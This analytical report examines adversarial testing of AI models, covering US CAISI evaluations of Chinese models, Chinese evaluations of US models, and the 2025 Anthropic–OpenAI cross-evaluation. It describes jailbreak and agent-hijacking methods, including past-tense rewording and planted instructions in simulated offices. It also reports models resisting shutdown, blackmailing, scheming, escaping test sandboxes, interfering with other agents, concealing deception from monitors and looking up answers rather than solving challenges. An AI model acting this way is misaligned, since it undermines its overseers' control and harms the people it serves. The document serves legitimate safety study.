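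If G is 20, the first week has an expected return of 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.6, which is worth the cost. The return falls to 1.39 in the second week, 1.20 in the third and 1.02 in the fourth. A fifth week would return only 0.86, so the search ends after four. By then the testers have had a 59% chance of finding the flaw if it exists.

The table gives other cases and adds a value for keeping the flaw secret. It assumes that outsiders know both values and also started at 0.4.

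| Value if reported | Value if kept secret | Weeks of searching | Chance of finding a flaw that exists | Testing state's estimate after finding nothing | Outsiders' estimate after "we found nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 40 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

A rival state that would gain little from finding a flaw won't search for one, yet it could still truthfully report that it had found nothing. The more it would gain, the longer it will search, and the more informative its report will be if it finds nothing. Hostility helps here, because a government that badly wants to embarrass its rival will keep looking after an indifferent one has given up.

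A state that trusted the model would not search either. With G at 20, searching is worthwhile only if p is above 1 / (0.2 × 20) = 0.25. A rival's suspicion is therefore useful because it leads the rival to search.

Real governments don't make this calculation, and outsiders can only guess at the numbers. The cost of searching also changes, apparently fast in the case of ordinary software. TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* describes tests with Anthropic's Mythos that reportedly uncovered 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in a month. If the weekly cost in the example fell from 1 to 0.5, a state that had stopped after four weeks would find it worthwhile to search for another three weeks.

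### When silence is worth more than disclosure

In Beniers and colleagues' model, searching takes effort, so people look only for evidence they want to present and never conceal what they find. This no longer holds once a finding has a private use, because people then have a reason to search for evidence they would rather conceal.

In the last row of the table, a flaw is worth 20 to the testing state if it reports the flaw and 40 if it keeps it secret, so it searches for seven weeks instead of four. But it will announce that it found nothing whether or not it found the flaw. The announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and outsiders' estimate of the probability that the flaw exists stays at 0.40. A government that believed the announcement would wrongly lower its estimate to 0.12.

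How useful a secret flaw is to a rival depends on what the flaw allows. If a ministry uses AI agents, a foreign intelligence service that could hijack them might read the ministry's mail for months, and it would lose that access if it reported the flaw. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about biological weapons is much less useful to a government with its own laboratories, and leaving it in place could help terrorists. A rival therefore has more reason to report weapon jailbreaks than ways of hijacking agents, and its reports of finding none are more trustworthy for jailbreaks than for hijacking.

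Adding testers may not solve the problem. Kartik and colleagues found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* that when informants lose something by disclosing verifiable information, they can reveal less because others are also revealing, and an extra informant can leave the decision-maker worse off. A state that reports a useful flaw loses the chance to exploit it, so each of several rival states might leave the reporting to the others.

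### How governments treat software flaws

Governments already choose whether to disclose or keep zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws the maker doesn't know about. The United States has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to make this choice since 2010. An agency that finds a flaw recommends disclosing or keeping it, other agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work, and a review board votes if they disagree. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency must do so within seven business days. If the board decides to keep it, the board reviews the decision every year, or sooner if criminals or foreign states start using the flaw.

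The policy leans towards disclosure. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts the government's claim that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process. If a rival were that open, outsiders would lose little information. For example, if testers have a 0.7 chance of finding a flaw and their government withholds a tenth of what they find, outsiders hear "we found nothing" about a flawed model 37% of the time. Hearing it lowers their estimate of the probability that a model is flawed from 0.4 to 0.20, compared with 0.17 under complete openness.

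There are good reasons not to apply the 90% figure to a rival's AI model. It covers only the flaws that agencies submit for review, and the process exempts flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement or obtained from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. According to Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, agencies other than the National Security Agency weren't reviewing their flaws between 2010 and 2013. The figure also counts every flaw equally, while agencies have most reason to keep the most useful ones secret.

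The only figures the government has published don't settle the matter. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that 39 flaws were disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new and 10 were from earlier years and had previously been kept secret by a vote of the board. The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws reviewed or kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate a disclosure rate from it.

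Undisclosed flaws can also stay secret for years. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of vulnerabilities that a private seller had made available to the US government. The vulnerabilities generally survived for seven years or more before someone reported them or the maker removed them by accident. Flaws in AI models may not last as long, since developers replace models often, but the same trick can work on a model's successor.

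When American agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw, they consider the safety of Americans who use the software. That is the main argument for disclosure, and it is weaker when the users are mostly in a rival country. American testers who found a flaw in a Chinese model that American companies rely on would have to consider those companies. Chinese testers would have less reason to report a flaw in Mythos 5, which Chinese companies can't use.

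### Which reports outsiders can believe

Outsiders can believe a finding from a hostile tester if they can reproduce it. The testing state has to hand over the exact input, model version, settings and number of attempts, and the outsiders need access to the same version. The tester's motives then hardly matter, although outsiders should still judge for themselves how serious the result is. A finding too dangerous to publish can persuade only the few people allowed to see and repeat it.

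A rival's report that it found no flaws can't be checked by replaying an attack, as a report of a flaw can. The report arguably deserves extra trust when it concerns flaws the rival couldn't use itself, because a hostile state gives up a propaganda victory by making it. But the rival would also report finding nothing if it had found a flaw it could use.

The testing state's claim that it has stopped looking is weaker still, because the state could carry on looking in any office with a computer. Even if the claim is true today, cheaper tools may make it worthwhile to start again next month.

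Outsiders may learn more from what a government does than from what it reports. If a hostile state tested a model and then let its own ministries use it for sensitive work, it would be risking its own secrets on the result. Neither Washington nor Beijing is close to doing that. A refusal to use the model proves little, though, since a government may ban a rival's model for reasons unrelated to what its testers found.

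## What have the United States and China found when testing each other's models?

Testers in each country have tested the other's AI models without asking permission and published the results. American testers report that Chinese models are less capable than the best American ones and have been much easier to jailbreak or hijack, though the American results from 2026 are more mixed. Chinese researchers tend to test American and Chinese models side by side. In one of their rankings, an American model came first for safety, but every model did badly under the strongest attacks.

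These tests are the closest existing equivalent to red-teaming by a rival state. The testers use what a developer has released to the public. On the Chinese side, the published work comes from a state-backed institute, a university and private groups. Nobody outside the two governments knows what their intelligence services have found and kept secret.

### How CAISI tests a Chinese model

CAISI tests Chinese models because the White House told it to. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models, publish the results, and look for security flaws and foreign influence. CAISI explained this in September 2025 in its first report on the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senators were also pressing the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. In a letter of 1 August, which Senator Young's office (2025) published, they told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick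 that they were troubled by allegations that DeepSeek shares users' data with Beijing.

CAISI downloads a Chinese model's weights and runs them on servers it controls, so the developer never sees the prompts. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. A badly configured copy would score too low, so CAISI has to show that it set the model up properly, which it does by repeating public tests that the developer has already reported. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced the results of Z.ai, a Beijing company, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

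CAISI warns that testing through the developers' own services might give different results, especially on security.

CAISI tests for hijacking in a simulated office. An agent gets an ordinary task and tools for reading email, calendars and documents, and the testers hide an attack in that material. CAISI tried an earlier version of this approach on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that CAISI describes as simulating workplaces, travel booking, Slack and banking. For GLM-5.2, CAISI collected 31 attacks that are publicly available online. It found which attack worked best against each model on one set of scenarios, then counted that attack's successes on another set. A real attacker would also choose whatever works, and using new scenarios keeps lucky successes from inflating the count. CAISI also has an automated system that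 writes new attacks tailored to each model.

The jailbreak tests are similar. CAISI gives a model 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Other models grade the replies. CAISI separately measures how much of the requested detail each reply contains, because a jailbroken model can answer at length without giving anything useful.

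### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions than those running on leading American models. CAISI reported that hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

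The ratio of 12 doesn't show how often a business's agent would be hijacked, but press accounts of the full report give some of the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* puts the rate for phishing emails at 48% for V3.1 and zero for the leading American model.

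CAISI also asked 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted how often the answers repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated them four times as often as the American models, but Ticong shows that the rates were low. V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. In November 2025 CAISI put a larger set of questions to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. This is the easiest finding for Beijing to dismiss, because an American agency decided what counted as a party talking point.

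According to Daily Security Review, the researchers called the DeepSeek findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. DeepSeek released another model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week as the findings, and Tom's Hardware thought this might make some of the tests moot.

CAISI has published results that reflect badly on American models, even though it serves a government that wants bad news about Chinese ones. After its staff read the records of their tests on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI reported three cases in which GPT-5 had found the answer online instead of solving the challenge, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had done so. It found no such cases for DeepSeek's models.

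### CAISI's scores and the developers' own

CAISI usually scores a Chinese model lower than its developer does. In the 2025 report, the difference was clearest on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. The researchers attributed it to chance and to differences in how they and the developers set up the agents and how much text each agent could process. CAISI's scores on this benchmark are generally lower than other testers'.

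The disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro was larger. DeepSeek's figures showed it performing as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Both findings could be accurate, because the testers chose different tests. When CAISI ran public tests of science and mathematics, V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6, scoring 90% to Opus's 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, and 97% to 92% on a mathematics competition. V4 scored lower on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another language, with 44% to Opus's 60%. It also scored lower on a set of hacking challenges, 32% to 46%, although CAISI estimated V4's score from a subset of the challenges.

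CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not published the tasks, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on them. It also committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, which gives some protection against the selective reporting that might tempt a hostile tester. But DeepSeek can't check its PortBench score without the tasks.

CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

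p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 got 800 points and Opus 4.6 got 999, so Opus's odds of solving a given task are about 3.1 times V4's (10^(199/400)). If V4 solves a task half the time, Opus should solve it about 76% of the time, and GPT-5.5, with 1,260 points, about 93%. The scores depend on which tests CAISI includes and how much weight it gives them.

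Some findings favoured DeepSeek. V4 was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. In 2025 CAISI had said that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model.

CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out, but disputed Z.ai's claim that it ranked between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench to Opus 4.8's 61%, and CAISI found it significantly weaker even than Opus 4.6. Z.ai published no results on benchmarks for cyber abilities, hijacking or safeguards, so the American tests in those areas gave outsiders information they would otherwise have lacked.

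### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026

CAISI called GLM-5.2's security "mixed", a much milder verdict than DeepSeek had received. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, so testing with those alone would have produced a clean result. When the automated system wrote attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI ran that test on only one type of attack, five times for each model.

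GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attack software without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

In these safeguard tests, the American models ran with the filters used in their public versions, while the Chinese models ran without any added filters, as they would for someone who had downloaded them. This fairly compares what users can get, but it is a poor measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse. CAISI also points out that anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, so its results understate how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model.

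Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the American and British testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a few cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

One was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets in exploiting them. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). On average, they gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so on none. CAISI's own report that month had given GLM-5.2 21% on the same benchmark, so the test set-up alone can apparently shift a score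 by a few points.

In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders or alarms, so even a complete attack shows only that a model could compromise small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

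The American models were tested with their company-run filters switched off, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Shen, writing in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, presented the result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open-source AI. British participation makes the findings harder to dismiss as American trade policy. UK AISI has separately tested the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

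### Private testers

Private testers examined DeepSeek months before CAISI did. At the end of January 2025, researchers from the American technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 that made headlines because the model "failed every single test" (Fortune, 2025). They ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours. According to Cisco, they used the model's least random setting so that others could reproduce the results, and both people and software checked the replies.

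The jailbreaks worked on R1 for all 50 requests. They worked on OpenAI's o1-preview for 26% and on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for 96%, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. The sample is small. R1 and Llama differ by only two requests, and by the rule of three, R1 could still block up to about 6% of such attacks. Cisco, quoted in SecurityWeek, suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods had made its model less safe. Llama's score makes that explanation doubtful, since Meta has plenty of money.

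FAR.AI, an American AI safety research organisation, attacked DeepSeek V4-Pro in May 2026 through DeepSeek's own service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three simple attacks then got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every field. One, a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, V3.2, worked without changes. Of the other two, one took under an hour to prepare and the other took two and a half hours. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

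V4-Pro would have received a perfect score in a self-report that used only direct requests. The test also covers a gap in CAISI's work, since its evaluation of V4 that spring dealt only with ability and cost. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service, so any filters running there did not protect the model. They did not report trying the same attacks on an American model, so their result does not show how the two countries' models compare.

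The American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment made by UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The firm's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the lack of guardrails made K3 "a very good hacking model." But Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reported similar escapes in the preceding weeks, and some of their models had gone on to hack outside organisations, which K3 did not attempt.

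### Chinese tests of American models

The fullest Chinese studies come from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, nine of them American, eight Chinese and one French. The American ones include Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers assessed seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and a model's ability to copy itself. They placed each result in a green, yellow or red zone, where red means developers should suspend work on a model or withdraw it.

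No model reached the red zone. All were in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out a yellow rating for most of the models.

The lack of red ratings is a null result, and a fairly weak one for the closed American models, because the Shanghai researchers couldn't download them and refusals may have hidden some of their capabilities. American testers can get versions of their own country's closed models with the filters off.

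For the second edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and eight Chinese models. In hacking challenges, the agents quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and rarely recovered from a first mistake. The researchers also found that making 1 to 5% of a model's training data faulty was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated areas. Both editions call for collective action on AI risks, and neither edition's summary compares Chinese models with American ones.

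A team led from Fudan University in Shanghai, with co-authors in Australia and the United States, ranked models on safety in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 came first on all four measures for text. Under jailbreak attacks it scored 54% for robustness, ahead of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast at 46%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 41% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL at 33%. Qwen3-VL did better on tests that combined text and images, where it came second to GPT-5.2. Under the worst-case attacks, safety fell below 6% for all the models.

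On the standard safety tests, the team used Alibaba's software, Qwen3Guard, to judge most of the replies. A biased judge would presumably have favoured Alibaba's model, Qwen3-VL, so GPT-5.2's lead is more convincing. The team also used a Qwen model to remove easy questions from three of the five question sets. This probably left more of the questions that are hard for Qwen models, which may have lowered Qwen3-VL's scores.

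### Do the findings agree?

The table compares the jailbreak tests. The percentages measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

| Test | Chinese model | American models in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025: automated jailbreaks on 50 requests | DeepSeek R1 gave way on 100% | o1-preview 26%, Llama 3.1 405B 96% |
| CAISI, September 2025: one common jailbreak | DeepSeek R1-0528 answered 94% | 8% |
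| Ma and colleagues, January 2026: robustness to jailbreaks, text only | Qwen3-VL scored 33% | GPT-5.2 54%, Grok 4.1 Fast 46%, Gemini 3 Pro 41% |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026: three simple attacks | DeepSeek V4-Pro gave way on 98 to 100% | None reported |
| CAISI, July 2026: sensitive biology questions | GLM-5.2 answered fewer than other Chinese models | Answered far fewer than GLM-5.2 |

Testers on both sides found that the best closed American models resist jailbreaks better than the Chinese models they tested. The Fudan ranking is the strongest evidence for this, because the Fudan team had no obvious reason to want that result. Fudan found a much smaller gap than CAISI did, but the two tested different models with different attacks. CAISI's 8% figure measures resistance to a common, low-effort jailbreak. It is consistent with Fudan's finding that American models also fail badly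 under the worst attacks, and it does not show that they are safe.

Whether a model is open or closed may matter more than where it comes from. Llama, an American open-weight model, did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese one, did fairly well in CAISI's. Separating the two explanations would require testing more American open-weight models, and CAISI's 2025 comparison included only one, gpt-oss.

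CAISI's hijacking results have had less independent checking. Its main hijacking benchmark is private, so Chinese researchers can't rerun it, whereas anyone can repeat Cisco's test with HarmBench. The nearest Chinese equivalent comes from Tencent (2026), a competitor of DeepSeek, which planted malicious instructions for agents running on DeepSeek's agent software and scored each run with fixed rules and a second model. Shanghai AI Lab and CAISI both use Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI publishes, which should make it easier for them to compare methods.

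The best Chinese check on DeepSeek comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026 it ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the public service, without money or special access from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, or 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In another test, it freed up memory by stopping a different agent's program, despite an instruction not to interfere.

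Fangcun studied the model's own tendencies, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the American jailbreak figures. They show that a Chinese group will publish unflattering results about a leading Chinese model. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested.

### What officials said the tests showed

Lutnick said that CAISI's 2025 report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The agency had tested models from one foreign company, DeepSeek. In CAISI's tests, American models were far ahead in hacking and software engineering, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5 scored 90% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89%. Lutnick's statement also called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", a phrase that South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk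 by new US government report* (2025) highlighted. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argued that CAISI had conflated using DeepSeek's app with running its downloaded weights. The app sends users' data to DeepSeek, but people who download the weights can run them on their own machines, and any privacy risk then depends on who hosts the model. CAISI tested downloaded weights and counted downloads as a sign of growing risk to national security. Hartford found no evidence in the report that the models steal data or do anything else malicious.

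This is a good objection to the way officials used the report. The senators' August letter was about data reaching Beijing, and CAISI's tests could neither confirm nor refute that. Hartford goes too far elsewhere. His list of what CAISI had shown leaves out hijacking, which matters to a business wherever the model runs, because a hijacked agent can leak data from the company's servers. He also says that CAISI gave no method for its cost comparison, but according to Daily Security Review, CAISI explained in the report how it chose the models to compare and admitted the comparison's limits.

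Politicians have continued to overstate the findings. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) links to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 and mentions helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". That evaluation measured V4's capabilities and cost but did not test its safeguards.

### How DeepSeek and Beijing answered

The Chinese companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Fangcun's results, and Moonshot did not immediately comment on Kimi K3's escape. DeepSeek also seems not to have fixed every published flaw, since the V3.2 jailbreak still worked on V4-Pro. Struppek and colleagues note that a developer cannot repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a fix would have helped only users of DeepSeek's own service and later models.

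Other Chinese engineers treated jailbreaks as a real weakness. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that, by Huawei's own account, blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. Beijing has also made security accusations of its own, such as in its warning to Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models.

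## What happened when competing AI companies tested each other's models?

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, two competing American companies, ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each found weaknesses in the other's models, and each made mistakes because it was testing an unfamiliar system. In early 2026 they negotiated a binding contract for further tests, but neither has said whether they signed it. Unlike the government tests of foreign models, the 2025 tests had the owners' consent and help.

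### The arrangement in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer straight away, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can work either way. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

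The testers used the programming interface (API) available to any paying developer, so their results describe the models and not the ChatGPT or Claude apps, which may add instructions and filters. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models because they would have blocked the test prompts. Anthropic couldn't read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it dropped the tests that depend on that reasoning, whereas OpenAI's report quotes Claude's reasoning at length. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with Anthropic's tools. The companies swapped results before publishing to make serious misunderstandings less likely.

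### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's main tool was an automated auditor, a version of Claude that made up scenarios and played the user in them. The published scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without information identifying the model being tested.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with serious crimes when the developer's instructions encouraged it. They helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials and stolen identities, gave recipes for bombs and methamphetamine, and advised on attacks on sporting events and dams. In most cases a direct request was enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious.

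The auditor also looked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. All the models sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional, and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4 did so most often. They usually suggested at first that the user seek help, but started encouraging them after a few turns.

In a separate set of fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. At these rates, a tester who ran 20 trials on each model would have an 82% chance of seeing no blackmail from o4-mini (0.99²⁰) and a 15% chance of seeing none from o3.

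Bowman and colleagues concluded that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned", and that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. In the same few weeks, Anthropic got a different result for o3 from another of its automated auditors, which made many short attempts to draw out bad behaviour. On that test, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

### What OpenAI found

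OpenAI tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) by asking about real people and obscure facts without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. In the test about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also hallucinated more. On the short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A hostile tester could truthfully have reported only that Claude refuses most questions, or only that o3 invents facts.

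To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly resisted, but both were vulnerable to requests put in the past tense. For example, they refused to give effective tactics for promoting racism but listed tactics that had worked "in the past". o3 was less vulnerable to this.

In another test the models had to act as maths tutors who never give away the answer, and OpenAI tried to persuade them to reveal it. The most effective prompt, written as a calm message from a fellow tutor evaluating the teaching, fooled six of the seven models or settings tested. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on.

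OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model breaks rules to reach a goal and then hides that it did so. It ran each model 100 times on each of 13 simulated tasks it had built with Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation. In one task, the model gets access to a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, then faces a situation where using it would help a great deal. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on schemed more.

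### How much was new to the other side?

OpenAI said that Anthropic's results on misuse broadly matched its own work, and that it had already seen its reasoning models do well internally. Anthropic's tests for whistleblowing, spiritual talk and bizarre behaviour went beyond the areas OpenAI prioritised, and OpenAI singled them out as unfamiliar.

Anthropic first noticed whistleblowing in Claude and then tested OpenAI's models for it, which shows how a competitor can help. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists when executives tried to restore priority to luxury areas. Nobody had told it to contact them, although the auditor had urged it to act independently and shown it a file of press contacts.

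Anthropic was less specific about what it had learned, mentioning new evidence on alignment, robustness and instruction following. One finding seems especially useful to a developer that monitors its models. When o3 was about to deceive someone, it typically stated this outright in its reasoning. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying in its reasoning even as it misled people, which would make its deception harder for a monitor to detect.

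### Mistakes that came from unfamiliarity

Some testing mistakes made the other company's models look worse than they were. Anthropic had the models use tools through a text format designed for Claude instead of the one OpenAI provides. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations, often stopping after writing that they would use a tool, and Bowman and colleagues blamed their own set-up for this. They also withheld scores for deception and self-preservation, because the auditor had often failed to stage those scenarios properly and the judge had struggled to follow them.

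OpenAI's automated grader often mistook Claude's refusals for compliance, because Claude tends to decline a request by steering towards a lawful alternative. When a simulated landlord asked how to hide his prejudice from prospective tenants, Opus 4 replied with lawful screening criteria, and the grader marked this as a failure. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI concluded that grading errors caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models.

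A few such errors can lower the main score a lot, because it covers only the most harmful tenth of the attempts. With 1,200 attempts, that is 120. If a model resisted everything but the grader misread 12 of its refusals, its score would fall from 1.0 to about 0.9, even though the grader was right 99% of the time.

Other mistakes probably hid flaws. For one test, OpenAI took prompts that human red-teamers had used to make particular OpenAI models disobey their instructions, and replayed them word for word on Claude. Claude did better than any OpenAI model, which OpenAI said was to be expected. OpenAI also built nearly all of its scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. Neither company reported spending weeks devising new attacks on the other's models, as a determined rival would. That matters because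 in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, all 31 ready-made hijacking attacks failed where tailored ones succeeded.

The two reports' failure to find some flaws is weak evidence that those flaws were absent. Anthropic's researchers said they were unsure how many real problems their tests would catch, and the less likely a test is to catch a problem, the less a negative result shows. They were somewhat reassured that the models had already been in public use for some time, but this doesn't apply to a model that hasn't been released.

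### The draft agreement of 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks. It relied on a person with direct knowledge of them, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. Under the legally binding contract being discussed, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, adds that lawyers were working on the final terms early in the year and that both companies declined to comment.

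Press accounts disagree about whether the deal is still being negotiated. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describe the negotiations as ongoing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal fell through, but its source is a podcast's remark that the companies had abandoned it "for unknown reasons".

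The Information's report supports neither version. It dates the talks to early in the year, and its source did not make clear whether the companies had finished the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents. The most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company appears to have announced a contract or published any tests under one by early December.

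If the deal did fail, nobody has reported why. Ehsan suggests trade secrets, distillation (training a model on another's outputs) and legal liability as possible reasons. The liability point draws on an argument by Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company and has proposed that laboratories review each other's models before release. Musk said a company that released a model despite a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability. These reasons are inferences about what lawyers might have feared, and the 2025 exercise went ahead despite the same risks.

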